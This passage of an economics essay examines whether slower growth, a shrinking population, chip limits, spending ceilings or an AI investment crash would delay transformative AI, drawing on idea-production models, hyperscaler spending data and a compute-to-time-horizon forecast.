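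Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would want to wait in both cases. The risk at launch would fall from 50% to 6%, or from 20% to 2.4%, while twenty years of other dangers at 0.1% a year would add only about 2%. But these figures hold only if safety research keeps its pace in a poorer world. If slower growth slowed safety research as much as AI, the launch would be just as dangerous twenty years later, and the delay would be a loss by either measure.

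## The view that growth could slow enough to put AI out of reach

All these comparisons assume that delayed AI eventually arrives, but it might not if research effort shrinks while ideas keep getting harder to find. Economists have worked out how that combination can nearly stop progress, although they were mostly studying living standards, not AI.

### More researchers for the same progress

Computer chips are a well-known case of ideas getting harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. To keep the same pace, the number of researchers had to grow by roughly 7% a year for about four decades. They also looked at other industries, products and firms, and everywhere found research effort rising while results per researcher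 fell.

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over about twenty doublings. If λ, the exponent on effort in the idea-production law, is 1, this implies that β, which measures how fast ideas get harder to find, is about 0.2 for chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate that β is around 3 for productivity more broadly. At that value, research effort has to grow 3% a year to keep productivity growing at 1%.

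Much of America's past growth came from changes that cannot continue forever, such as longer schooling and a rising share of people doing research. In *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Aschenbrenner highlights a calculation in which these temporary sources account for about 1.7 percentage points of the country's 2% annual growth since the 1950s. Once they run out, long-run growth depends on continued population growth.

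### What happens if research effort shrinks

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens if the population shrinks instead of growing. A stable population needs slightly more than two children per woman, and the UN figures he cites are 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. In his model everyone has some chance of producing ideas, so research effort falls with the population.

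Suppose effort starts at E₀ and shrinks at a rate η (eta) per year, so that after t years it equals E₀e^(−ηt). The idea-production law then becomes

growth rate of A = α × E₀^λ × e^(−ληt) / A^β

where A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Multiplying both sides by A^β and integrating over time gives

A^β = A₀^β × [1 + (βg/(λη)) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]

where A₀ is today's technology and g is its growth rate today. As the years pass, e^(−ληt) shrinks towards zero, and technology approaches a ceiling:

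A* = A₀ × (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

If productivity grows 1% a year today, β is 3, λ is 1 and effort shrinks by 0.5% a year, then βg/(λη) is 6, and productivity never exceeds about 1.9 times today's level (the cube root of 7). Half of that rise takes roughly 85 years. If effort shrinks by 1% a year instead, the ceiling is about 1.6 times today's level.

Productivity has a ceiling in this example because effort shrinks, not because ideas get harder to find. Even if β were zero, productivity would stop at 7.4 times today's level. With constant effort, productivity has no ceiling, but progress can still become extremely slow. If β is 3, productivity takes about 230 years to double and 33,000 years to grow tenfold.

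Jones also finds that a society can wait too long to raise its birth rate. In his main calibration, policies that do so can still restore lasting growth when productivity growth has fallen to 0.25% a year. Below about 0.1%, even the best policy ends in a shrinking population, because there is by then so much knowledge per person that one more child's ideas would add very little.

### How a century becomes never

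The view that even a century's delay is short is most plausible if progress slows to a fixed fraction of its old rate. If effort keeps shrinking, progress keeps slowing, and the delay depends on how close the goal is to the ceiling on total progress.

| Productivity needed | Wait if growth stays at 1% a year | Wait if effort shrinks 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times today's | 41 years | 101 years |
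| 1.9 times today's | 64 years | 750 years |
| 2 times today's | 69 years | Forever |

Raising the goal by about 5% turns a 750-year wait into an infinite one. A wait of 100,000 years would matter little on Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy, but a permanent one would. Christiano expected growth to end because technology would approach its limits. In Jones's model, growth ends much earlier because too few people are left to reach those limits. A population of eight billion that shrinks by 0.5% a year falls to 80 million in about 920 years.

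But transformative AI doesn't require any particular level of economy-wide productivity, and AI software improves much faster than 1% a year. The next table applies the formula to other technologies, again with λ at 1 and effort shrinking by 0.5% a year from now on. The values of β for software are only illustrative.

| Technology | Growth today | β | Ceiling | Equivalent progress at today's pace |
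|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy-wide productivity | 1% a year | 3 | 1.9× | 65 years |
| Chip density | 2× every two years | 0.2 | 700,000× | 39 years |
| AI software | 3× a year | 3 | 9× | 2 years |
| AI software | 3× a year | 1 | 220× | 5 years |
| AI software | 3× a year | 0.2 | 180,000,000× | 17 years |

If research effort on AI software started to shrink now, it would never produce more than another two years' worth of progress at today's pace, assuming ideas get harder to find as quickly as they do in the wider economy. If they get harder to find only as quickly as in chip-making, the limit would be seventeen years' worth. If transformative AI needs five more years' worth, a halt before reaching it is a serious possibility at the economy-wide rate but not at the chip-making rate. The field is still expanding, so a decline starting now would be a sharp reversal.

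### How much innovation is left?

Hanson reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* (2023). He argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, so innovation "grinds to a halt" when the economy shrinks. As one reader objected, a smaller economy would still innovate, only more slowly. But if the economy shrinks exponentially, its total future output is finite, so on Hanson's assumption its total future innovation is finite too.

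He estimates that amount in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Take two economies of equal size, one halving every H years and the other doubling every D years. Everything the shrinking economy will ever produce equals what the growing one produces in

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. World output has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. If it halved every 60 years, which is what population would do with about 1.5 children per woman, the entire decline would contain as much innovation as 43 years of growth. Hanson guessed that population would peak in about thirty years, which left roughly 73 years' worth of innovation. Halving times of 30 and 120 years give 58 and 92. He thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI within that limit, and in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he mentions it only as an off chance.

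Hanson expects growth to pause for several centuries and then resume, because fertility should eventually recover. Jones suggests this might happen as groups that have many children make up a growing share of the population. In Israel, for example, ultra-Orthodox women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If growth restarts, the wait for transformative AI is finite again, and the century view could still hold with several centuries in place of one.

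People might lose knowledge in the meantime. Jones cites evidence that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years, but the economist who discussed that case thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

In a chapter on stagnation in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill worried that progress could stall for a very long time, leaving civilization with dangerous technologies but not the means to protect itself from them. This is close to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's point about the years spent at each level of technology. MacAskill has since turned to preparing for advanced AI. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI "in the next few years or five years". If it does arrive that soon, it will probably come long before the stagnation he described.

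### Limits to transistors

Chips could stop improving even if there were plenty of researchers. Manufacturers can still fit more transistors on a chip, but according to Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and had risen back to roughly its 2005 level by about 2023. Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors per chip that gives the lowest cost per transistor, so by that standard Moore's law ended more than a decade ago.

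Compute per dollar kept improving anyway, partly because designers got more operations out of each transistor with circuits specialised for AI. But if transistors keep getting more expensive, chipmakers will need customers who can pay more for denser chips, and a stagnant economy might not have enough such customers. Hanson notes that a shrinking economy also loses economies of scale. That would hurt chipmakers badly, since they have to recover the cost of a factory from the chips they sell.

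Physics also limits how small transistors can get. A transistor is a switch, and smaller switches need less energy to flip. Below a certain size, ordinary heat can flip them at random. One estimate for silicon puts the smallest workable gate, the part that controls the current, at 4 to 5 nanometres. Manufacturing sets another limit, because circuits are printed with light, which can't draw features much smaller than its wavelength. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they scatter electrons and blur the pattern.

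*Predicting GPU Performance*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates where such limits would leave graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind most AI. It fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and finds that transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all the progress. It assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometres and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. On those assumptions, the model predicts that GPUs of the present design will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, already performs about 0.7 × 10^14, so the remaining gain would be between about 1.5-fold and 15-fold.

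That range is too pessimistic as a limit on AI hardware because it leaves out chips with stacked layers of transistors and the low-precision circuits that perform most AI computation. Asterisk estimated that stacking and better packaging could raise density at least tenfold by 2030, and that specialised chips might provide up to another tenfold gain. Epoch AI also cites a 2020 forecast in which the price of compute levels off only after a millionfold improvement.

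Even if chips stopped improving, companies could still buy more of them, though growth in compute would then depend entirely on spending. AI progress would stop altogether only if all four factors behind effective compute stalled. Limits to transistors could not stall all four on their own, but stagnation eventually could.

### Will the population fall first?

Timing is the main weakness of the argument from population. The UN projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak in the mid-2080s, at about 10.3 billion. The peak could come sooner, as Asia Times describes a drop in rich countries' fertility from low to very low levels over the past decade, and a faster decline in poor countries. Pethokoukis, a writer on economic policy, thinks people are probably already having too few children to keep the world's population constant in the long run. But a population with many young adults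 keeps growing for decades after that point, and even Hanson guesses that the peak will come in the 2050s.

Many AI forecasts are much shorter. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. It gives a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. Even if AI could not do most knowledge work until 2050, ten more years would bring the date to 2060, more than two decades before the UN's peak.

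Population matters more for longer timelines. If transformative AI is thirty years away at the present rate of progress, halving that rate would delay it until about 2086, and by then the population might be falling.

Research effort can also grow while the population shrinks. Suppose one person in a thousand does research today, and that share rises 2% a year. It would reach one in a hundred after about 116 years. If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, it falls by 44% over that time, but the number of researchers still grows more than fivefold.

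Jones has pointed out that the world missed talent because China and India were poor and women faced barriers to becoming inventors. Using more of that talent would raise the ceiling on productivity, but a one-time gain would not remove it. In the earlier example, doubling research effort once raises the ceiling from 1.9 to about 2.4 times today's productivity.

### When machines do the research

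AI could remove the ceiling, as both Jones and Hanson acknowledge. Machines can supply research effort too, and companies can build more of them while the human population falls. AI could also remove the ceiling without replacing researchers, by making them more productive. If their number shrinks by 0.5% a year, AI that makes each of them 0.5% more productive every year keeps total effort constant, and the ceiling disappears. To keep economy-wide productivity growing at 1% a year, with β at 3, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5% more productive each year. METR's disputed estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic suggests a much larger gain there.

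Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that full automation should happen eventually even without rapid improvements in machines. They assume only that people can build machines to do all work at some cost, and reason that rising wages will one day make those machines worth buying. If a machine costs three times as much as the worker it would replace, and wages grow 2% a year, the machine becomes worth buying after about 55 years.

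That argument may fail in the stagnant world Jones describes, because wages there eventually stop rising. If they level off at 1.9 times today's wages, nobody will buy the machine unless its price falls. Trammell and Korinek are also less certain about the effect of automating research alone, since other constraints on the research process could still limit growth.

A permanent halt therefore seems unlikely if growth slows from now on, because AI already helps with research and the population will probably keep growing for decades. A halt would have been a more serious possibility if progress had been slow since the 1950s. In the earlier examples of such a slowdown, AI reaches its present state in 2096 or 2126, after the UN expects world population to peak. The remaining work might then fall to a shrinking number of researchers with little help from AI, so a delay that looked like a century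 could become much longer. But birth rates tend to fall as countries get richer, so the population might also peak later in a poorer world.

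## Whether slower economic growth would reduce spending on AI

A shrinking population would take decades to leave AI research short of people. A weak economy could slow AI progress much sooner by leaving less money for chips, but how much it would do so depends on whether spending on AI is still rising as a share of economic output.

Compare two economies that start at the same size, one growing 2% a year and the other 1%. After 20 years the first has grown by a factor of 1.486 and the second by 1.220, so the slower one is 18% smaller. If both spend the same share of output on AI, the slower one also spends 18% less on it. When compute is growing fourfold a year, the time needed to make up that gap is

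log(1.486 / 1.220) / log 4 = 0.14 years

or about seven weeks. Two decades of growing at half the speed would set AI companies back by less than two months.

Compute can't realistically grow fourfold a year for 20 years, since that would multiply it a trillionfold. In the opposite case, AI's share of output has hit a ceiling and neither chips nor software is improving, so effective compute grows only as fast as the economy. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes about 349 years (log 1,000 / log 1.02), and at 1% it takes 694. Halving economic growth then causes a delay of 345 years, rather than the seven weeks in the fourfold case.

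Something in between is more likely. If the share stays fixed but compute per dollar still improves 1.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase in compute takes 16.2 years in the faster economy and 16.6 in the slower one, a difference of about five months. The cap on the share causes a much longer delay, since the same increase would have taken only five years with compute growing fourfold a year. However, compute per dollar might not keep improving 1.5-fold a year, because chipmakers fund research from their sales, which would also have almost stopped growing.

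### How fast spending has grown

Most of the money spent on AI comes from the hyperscalers, a few companies with enormous networks of data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Change on the year before | Compared with US output |
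|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | – | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | +98% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | +44% | 3.4% |

Between 2022 and 2026, US output grew by about 24% in dollar terms while these firms' spending grew almost fivefold.

Forecasts of AI spending made early in the year have tended to be too low. In February 2026, the four largest spenders planned to invest about $650 billion that year, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By November they were on track for more than $720 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Advisor Perspectives (2026) calculates that AI companies raised their investment plans by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026, but estimates that growth in AI investment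 peaked at 85% in 2024 and will keep falling until 2030.

The leading AI labs have expanded even faster than the hyperscalers, partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the total and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the total triples, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the total.

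The AI industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to keep quadrupling its compute. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

### How long the share can keep rising

AI spending's current share of US output depends on what counts as AI spending. Wachter and Wachter divide the five firms' worldwide spending by US output, which makes the share look large. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, Juniewicz (2026), another Epoch AI researcher, counts only private investment inside the United States and, for computers, only the part above the earlier trend. This gives a share of about 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026.

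Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment at 0.9% of world output, including private and foreign companies but excluding the hyperscalers' ordinary spending. This is probably the best figure for estimating a ceiling, because AI companies sell and borrow all over the world.

Nobody knows where the ceiling is. Goldman Sachs says investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of output. American housing investment reached 6.6% in 2005, according to *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). The table shows how many years the share would take to rise from 0.9% to various ceilings if the world economy grew 3% a year.

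| Ceiling, as a share of world output | If AI spending grows 70% a year | If it grows 40% a year | If it grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 5% | 3.4 years | 5.6 years | 11 years |
| 10% | 4.8 years | 7.8 years | 16 years |

Hyperscaler investment has grown about 70% a year since early 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*. At that pace, AI spending would reach even a ceiling of 10% of world output in less than five years. If the world economy grew 1% a year instead of 3%, spending would reach the 5% ceiling about seven weeks sooner, although 5% would then be a slightly smaller sum.

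The share could also stop rising well before any historical ceiling. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts on average expect spending to jump to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stay there until 2030. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce expects spending by nine American and Chinese companies to rise 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion. One technology chief executive, quoted by Advisor Perspectives, thinks spending could reach $4 trillion in 2030, or roughly 3% of world output.

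A reasonable guess is that the share will keep rising for three to six more years if investors stay willing, but they may not. The ceiling would rise if AI made the economy much larger. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the investment planned for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. In their scenarios, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030. A sector that large could afford to invest more than 5% of output in itself.

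### Would a weak economy lower the share?

A weak economy could also raise or lower the share itself. Hyperscalers earn much of their money from advertising, shopping and business software, which customers buy less of when they are poorer. *Finance and AI Timelines*, an online essay, argues that a recession or a long fall in share prices would force AI companies to seek profits by moving people from research to products such as customer-service chatbots. One reader replied that rich technology companies or governments would continue the research.

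On the other hand, slow growth leaves savers with fewer good alternatives to AI and usually lowers interest rates. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School recalls that several big technology companies had huge cash reserves before the AI boom that they would not spend. A stagnant economy might produce more idle cash, and some of it could go into AI.

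Events in late 2026 give some support to this. AI companies found it harder to raise money even though the US economy was growing strongly. NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data* reported that inflation was above target, the government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again. Borrowing would probably have been cheaper in a slower economy. So a long, mild stagnation might leave AI's share unchanged or raise it, while a recession bad enough to frighten lenders would probably lower it.

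### Why bigger projects take longer

Edelman and Ho, two researchers at Epoch AI, expect compute to grow more slowly even if the economy does well. They base this on lead time, the time from planning a project to putting the resulting AI model into use. Investors don't know how much a thousand times more compute would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They would rather pay for perhaps ten times more and see what it earns before deciding on the next increase. Larger increases have longer lead times, so investors have to wait longer to see what they earn.

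| What the AI company needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

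Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute when Edelman and Ho wrote, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, someone would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to around 2035, because the delays from successive steps add up.

Edelman and Ho are unsure how large the effect will be. With better benchmarks, investors might be able to judge what a model is worth before it goes on sale. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Governments could pay for a crash programme, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and robots might speed up construction. Edelman and Ho think lead times might increase by only half as much as they estimate, but they are confident that lead times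 will lengthen. They also expect that labs can keep scaling up training for another year or two by using a larger share of their compute for it.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. According to Epoch AI, its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. But shortages of the kind Edelman and Ho describe have become more visible. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports that, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe.

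Long lead times make slow economic growth matter less, because a company waiting four years for a chip factory can't speed it up much with the extra money a richer economy would provide. But long lead times also increase the harm from a sudden crash. If investors cancel a factory today, fewer chips will be available several years from now.

### Recessions and crashes

A crash can cut investment within months, whereas slow growth takes decades to make an economy 18% smaller. The closest precedent for AI is the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. After adjusting for prices, American businesses' investment in computers, software and communications equipment grew 24% a year between 1995 and 2000. It fell by almost 11% in 2001, rose modestly in 2002 and grew 21% in 2003. Three more years of growth at the earlier rate would have nearly doubled investment from its 2000 level, but it rose only about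 10%, leaving it about two and a half years behind the trend.

Telecommunications companies were at the centre of the crash. Their boom began in 1997 and turned to bust in 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) describes this and how highly inaccurate forecasts of the market were. Many people thought internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, interviewed by Transformer, noticed at the time that it was only doubling each year.

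Lenain and Paltridge, in *After the Telecommunications Bubble*, find that telecommunications firms cut investment sharply but that the effect on the wider economy was relatively small. Telecommunications investment had peaked at only 1.2% of US output, according to Slok, and the recession was the mildest since the Second World War. Slok expects hyperscaler spending to reach about 3% of output in 2027, so an AI crash could do more damage. That spending has been rising by about 0.85 percentage points of output a year and could fall just as fast, which would return it to its 2025 share in two years.

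A full depression is much rarer. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They put the risk of a depression at 0.5% a year, or about 10% over 20 years, and guessed that half of all depressions would delay such AI past 2043. That left a 95% chance that no depression would cause such a delay. They gave wars and regulation a 30% chance each of causing one.

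Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied mostly on the Great Depression, which they counted as the only depression in about 200 years to have slowed technology in the United States. Patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not recover until the 1960s, although people still invented a great deal in the 1930s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected AI within five or ten years to lower their estimated odds of derailment substantially. Over five years, their method gives only about a 1% chance that a depression would cause a delay. That estimate does not cover a crash confined to AI, which seems much more likely than a depression.

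### The argument about an AI bubble

By late 2025, many commentators assumed AI investment would crash and were asking when. The investor Harris Kupperman had calculated that the industry needed revenue of $160 billion a year for at least a decade to break even on its 2025 investment. He later raised this to $320 billion or more because data centres go out of date so quickly, Transformer reports. One of its readers thought AI revenue could plausibly grow that much within about five years.

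Revenue has since grown quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30% in early 2026, which suggests that companies had not built too many data centres. But the hyperscalers have roughly doubled their investment since 2025, so the revenue needed to justify it has also risen.

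People also disagree about how much a crash would slow the technology. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined investors, but nearly all of the lines were used. The optical-fibre networks built in the 1990s also became useful once demand caught up. AI chips may have less lasting value. Greenstein points out that companies design AI data centres to last perhaps three to five years, and that these centres are poorly suited to most other work. Transformer concludes that a crash would probably delay AGI, although companies that survived it could buy chips very cheaply.

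A reader of Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that AI would suffer more from a crash than the internet did, because AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and staff. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but replied that share prices can crash without investment falling much, and that past spending has already determined much of the growth in compute for the next couple of years. The reader changed their mind. Todd admitted, however, that his case had become weaker, since companies now pay for much more of their compute with debt.

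If spending on AI halved, the growth of the world's stock of AI compute would slow severely, but the stock would not shrink, at least until older chips started to wear out. The stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If spending had then stayed flat while chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the stock would have grown to about 1.9 times its size in the next year and 1.6 times in the year after, ignoring worn-out chips. If spending had halved instead, the stock would have grown to about 1.4 times its size in the first year.

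### Spending in December 2026

Investors have become much more worried this autumn. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the sell-off came after American voters rejected new data centres in November. Later that month the Nasdaq fell 10% in a week, its worst week since 2020. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) blames high interest rates, growing debt and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, among other things. By 25 November, lenders were demanding almost 18% a year to hold the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, according to *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (CNA, 2026).

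Shares dropped again on 4 December, partly because investors worried about OpenAI's revenue targets (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026). One economist told NDTV Profit that the bubble was deflating but had not burst. The technology analyst Dan Ives called November's selling a panic and thought it was the wrong time to sell.

The hyperscalers have not yet cut their spending. The five largest spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, more than double the $105.8 billion of a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Alphabet plans to spend significantly more in 2027, though Microsoft has trimmed its 2026 forecast. In a November survey reported by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within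 six months.

Contracts limit how quickly spending can fall. The five firms have promised to spend more than $3 trillion in the coming years, including $1.3 trillion on future leases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. But some of those leases last up to 30 years, and some of the money is for things other than data centres, so the total is a poor guide to how much they must spend next year.

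Components, as well as money, are in short supply. Buyers have already reserved almost all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers can make in 2027 and 2028, according to Moody's. Earlier this year, Meta raised its spending forecast partly because it expected to pay more for components. Some of the growth in spending has therefore gone into higher prices rather than more compute. A small cut in budgets might lower the price of memory more than it reduced the number of working chips.

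If lenders and shareholders had provided no money last quarter, the five firms would have had to cut spending by about 14%, because they spent $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Moody's figures suggest a cut of about 20%, since the five firms and CoreWeave generated $644 billion after dividends in the year to June and are likely to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. If compute is growing fourfold a year, a single cut of 14% to 20% would delay that growth by six to eight weeks, about the same delay as if the economy grew at 1% rather than 2% a year for 20 years.

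The cut would be harder on companies without large profits, such as CoreWeave and OpenAI. Anthropic has more protection because it raised $91 billion when it went public in November, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). The hyperscalers could keep building, but only as fast as their profits grew, so a weak economy would limit AI spending much more directly than it has during the boom.

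## How much later AI abilities arrive if compute grows more slowly

A cut in AI spending delays AI abilities only to the extent that those abilities depend on compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) conclude that this dependence is very strong. They calculate that if compute grows at half its old rate, time horizons also grow at half their old rate. When they published this in November 2025, it was unclear whether compute could keep growing as fast as before until 2030, partly because of the lengthening lead times described in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

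### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues start by assuming that a system's time horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by software efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

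Growth here means how fast the logarithm rises.

For software progress they use the idea-production law, but the only research effort they count is experiment compute. In the long run, software efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If companies keep splitting their compute between experiments and training in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate as the total, g, which gives

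growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Slower growth in compute delays AI abilities in two ways, because training runs grow more slowly and so does the number of ideas that researchers have enough compute to test.

Halving g halves the growth of time horizons as long as γ stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant from the steady growth of both time horizons and compute between 2019 and 2025. If γ had changed during those years, steady growth in compute would have produced unsteady growth in time horizons. They acknowledge that the relationship may not hold after 2025.

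### The test on Llama and Qwen

They also tested directly whether γ is constant. This required models that share the same algorithms but differ in compute, so they chose two families with openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

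They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks. This gave them 30 data points spanning about a ten-thousandfold range in training compute. They fitted lines with the same slope but a different starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on its line.

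The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained its smallest Llama model and its largest, which is about fifty times bigger, on the same body of text. The smallest model therefore had far more text for its size, and probably got less out of its compute than a better-balanced model would have. That would make the line too steep at the lower end and make it seem to flatten further up. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much compute a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss. With that adjustment, R² rose to 0.949.

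A curve in which γ falls as compute rises fit the points slightly better still, at 0.972. They do not regard the test as decisive, because it includes only two model families and some sign of flattening remains. The test also covers only one of their two assumptions. It holds the software fixed, so it provides no evidence about whether software progress depends on experiment compute.

The test gives a γ of about 0.45, and a separate estimate for OpenAI gives a λ/β of about 0.95. Together these imply that the exponential growth rate of time horizons is about 0.89 times that of compute. If compute quadrupled every year, time horizons would double about every 6.8 months, close to the observed seven months. If compute only doubled every year, they would double about every 13.6 months.

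### What a weak economy would do

The table uses the formula to compare different kinds of slowdown. In the baseline, compute grows 3.75-fold a year and time horizons double every seven months. The other cases change one or more of the factors behind compute.

| What changes | Growth of compute | Doubling time of time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.75× a year | 7 months |
| The economy stops growing, but AI's share of output keeps rising | 3.64× a year | 7.2 months |
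| AI's share stops rising, and the economy grows 3% a year | 1.55× a year | 21 months |
| AI's share stops rising, and so does the economy | 1.5× a year | 23 months |
| AI's share stops rising, chips stop improving, and the economy grows 3% a year | 1.03× a year | 26 years |

While AI's share of output is still rising, complete economic stagnation adds about five days to each doubling. Once that share stops rising, each doubling takes more than a year longer, even in a healthy economy.

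The last row overstates the delay because the formula gives software's eventual pace of improvement. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software gets halfway to a new pace within months when compute is growing fast, but if compute hardly grew, the adjustment would take many years. Software would keep improving in the meantime, and time horizons might still triple in the first decade.

### OpenAI's spending plans

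To model a more realistic slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that compute per dollar would improve as before. On this path, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

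If compute grows more slowly, time horizons reach one month at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. A one-week time horizon arrives about two years late, while a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability arrives seven years late.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them remains when the slowdown begins. Suppose compute grows at its old rate until the start of 2028, and then its growth rate halves. An ability that would have arrived at the start of 2029 has one year of progress left, which now takes two, so it arrives a year late. An ability due at the start of 2033 has five years left, which now take ten, so it arrives five years late. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, as requiring longer tasks does, because a model that completes month-long tasks half the time is still far from completing them 80% of the time.

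Diminishing returns would make all these delays longer. The flattening in Whitfill and colleagues' test suggested that γ might fall as compute rises. When they let it fall, the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. So a small bend in the line, which is hard to see in 30 data points, affects the forecast more than most of their other assumptions.

They call the whole scenario primarily illustrative. OpenAI's plans can change quickly, and its spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026.

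### Do researchers matter as well as compute?

Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out of their model, partly to keep the mathematics simple, and checked in an appendix how much this mattered. OpenAI's staff has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. If a shortage of money slowed hiring as much as it slowed compute growth, time-horizon growth would again fall by the full 50%.

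That check counts only human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume no software-only acceleration, and they say their forecast holds only until one begins.

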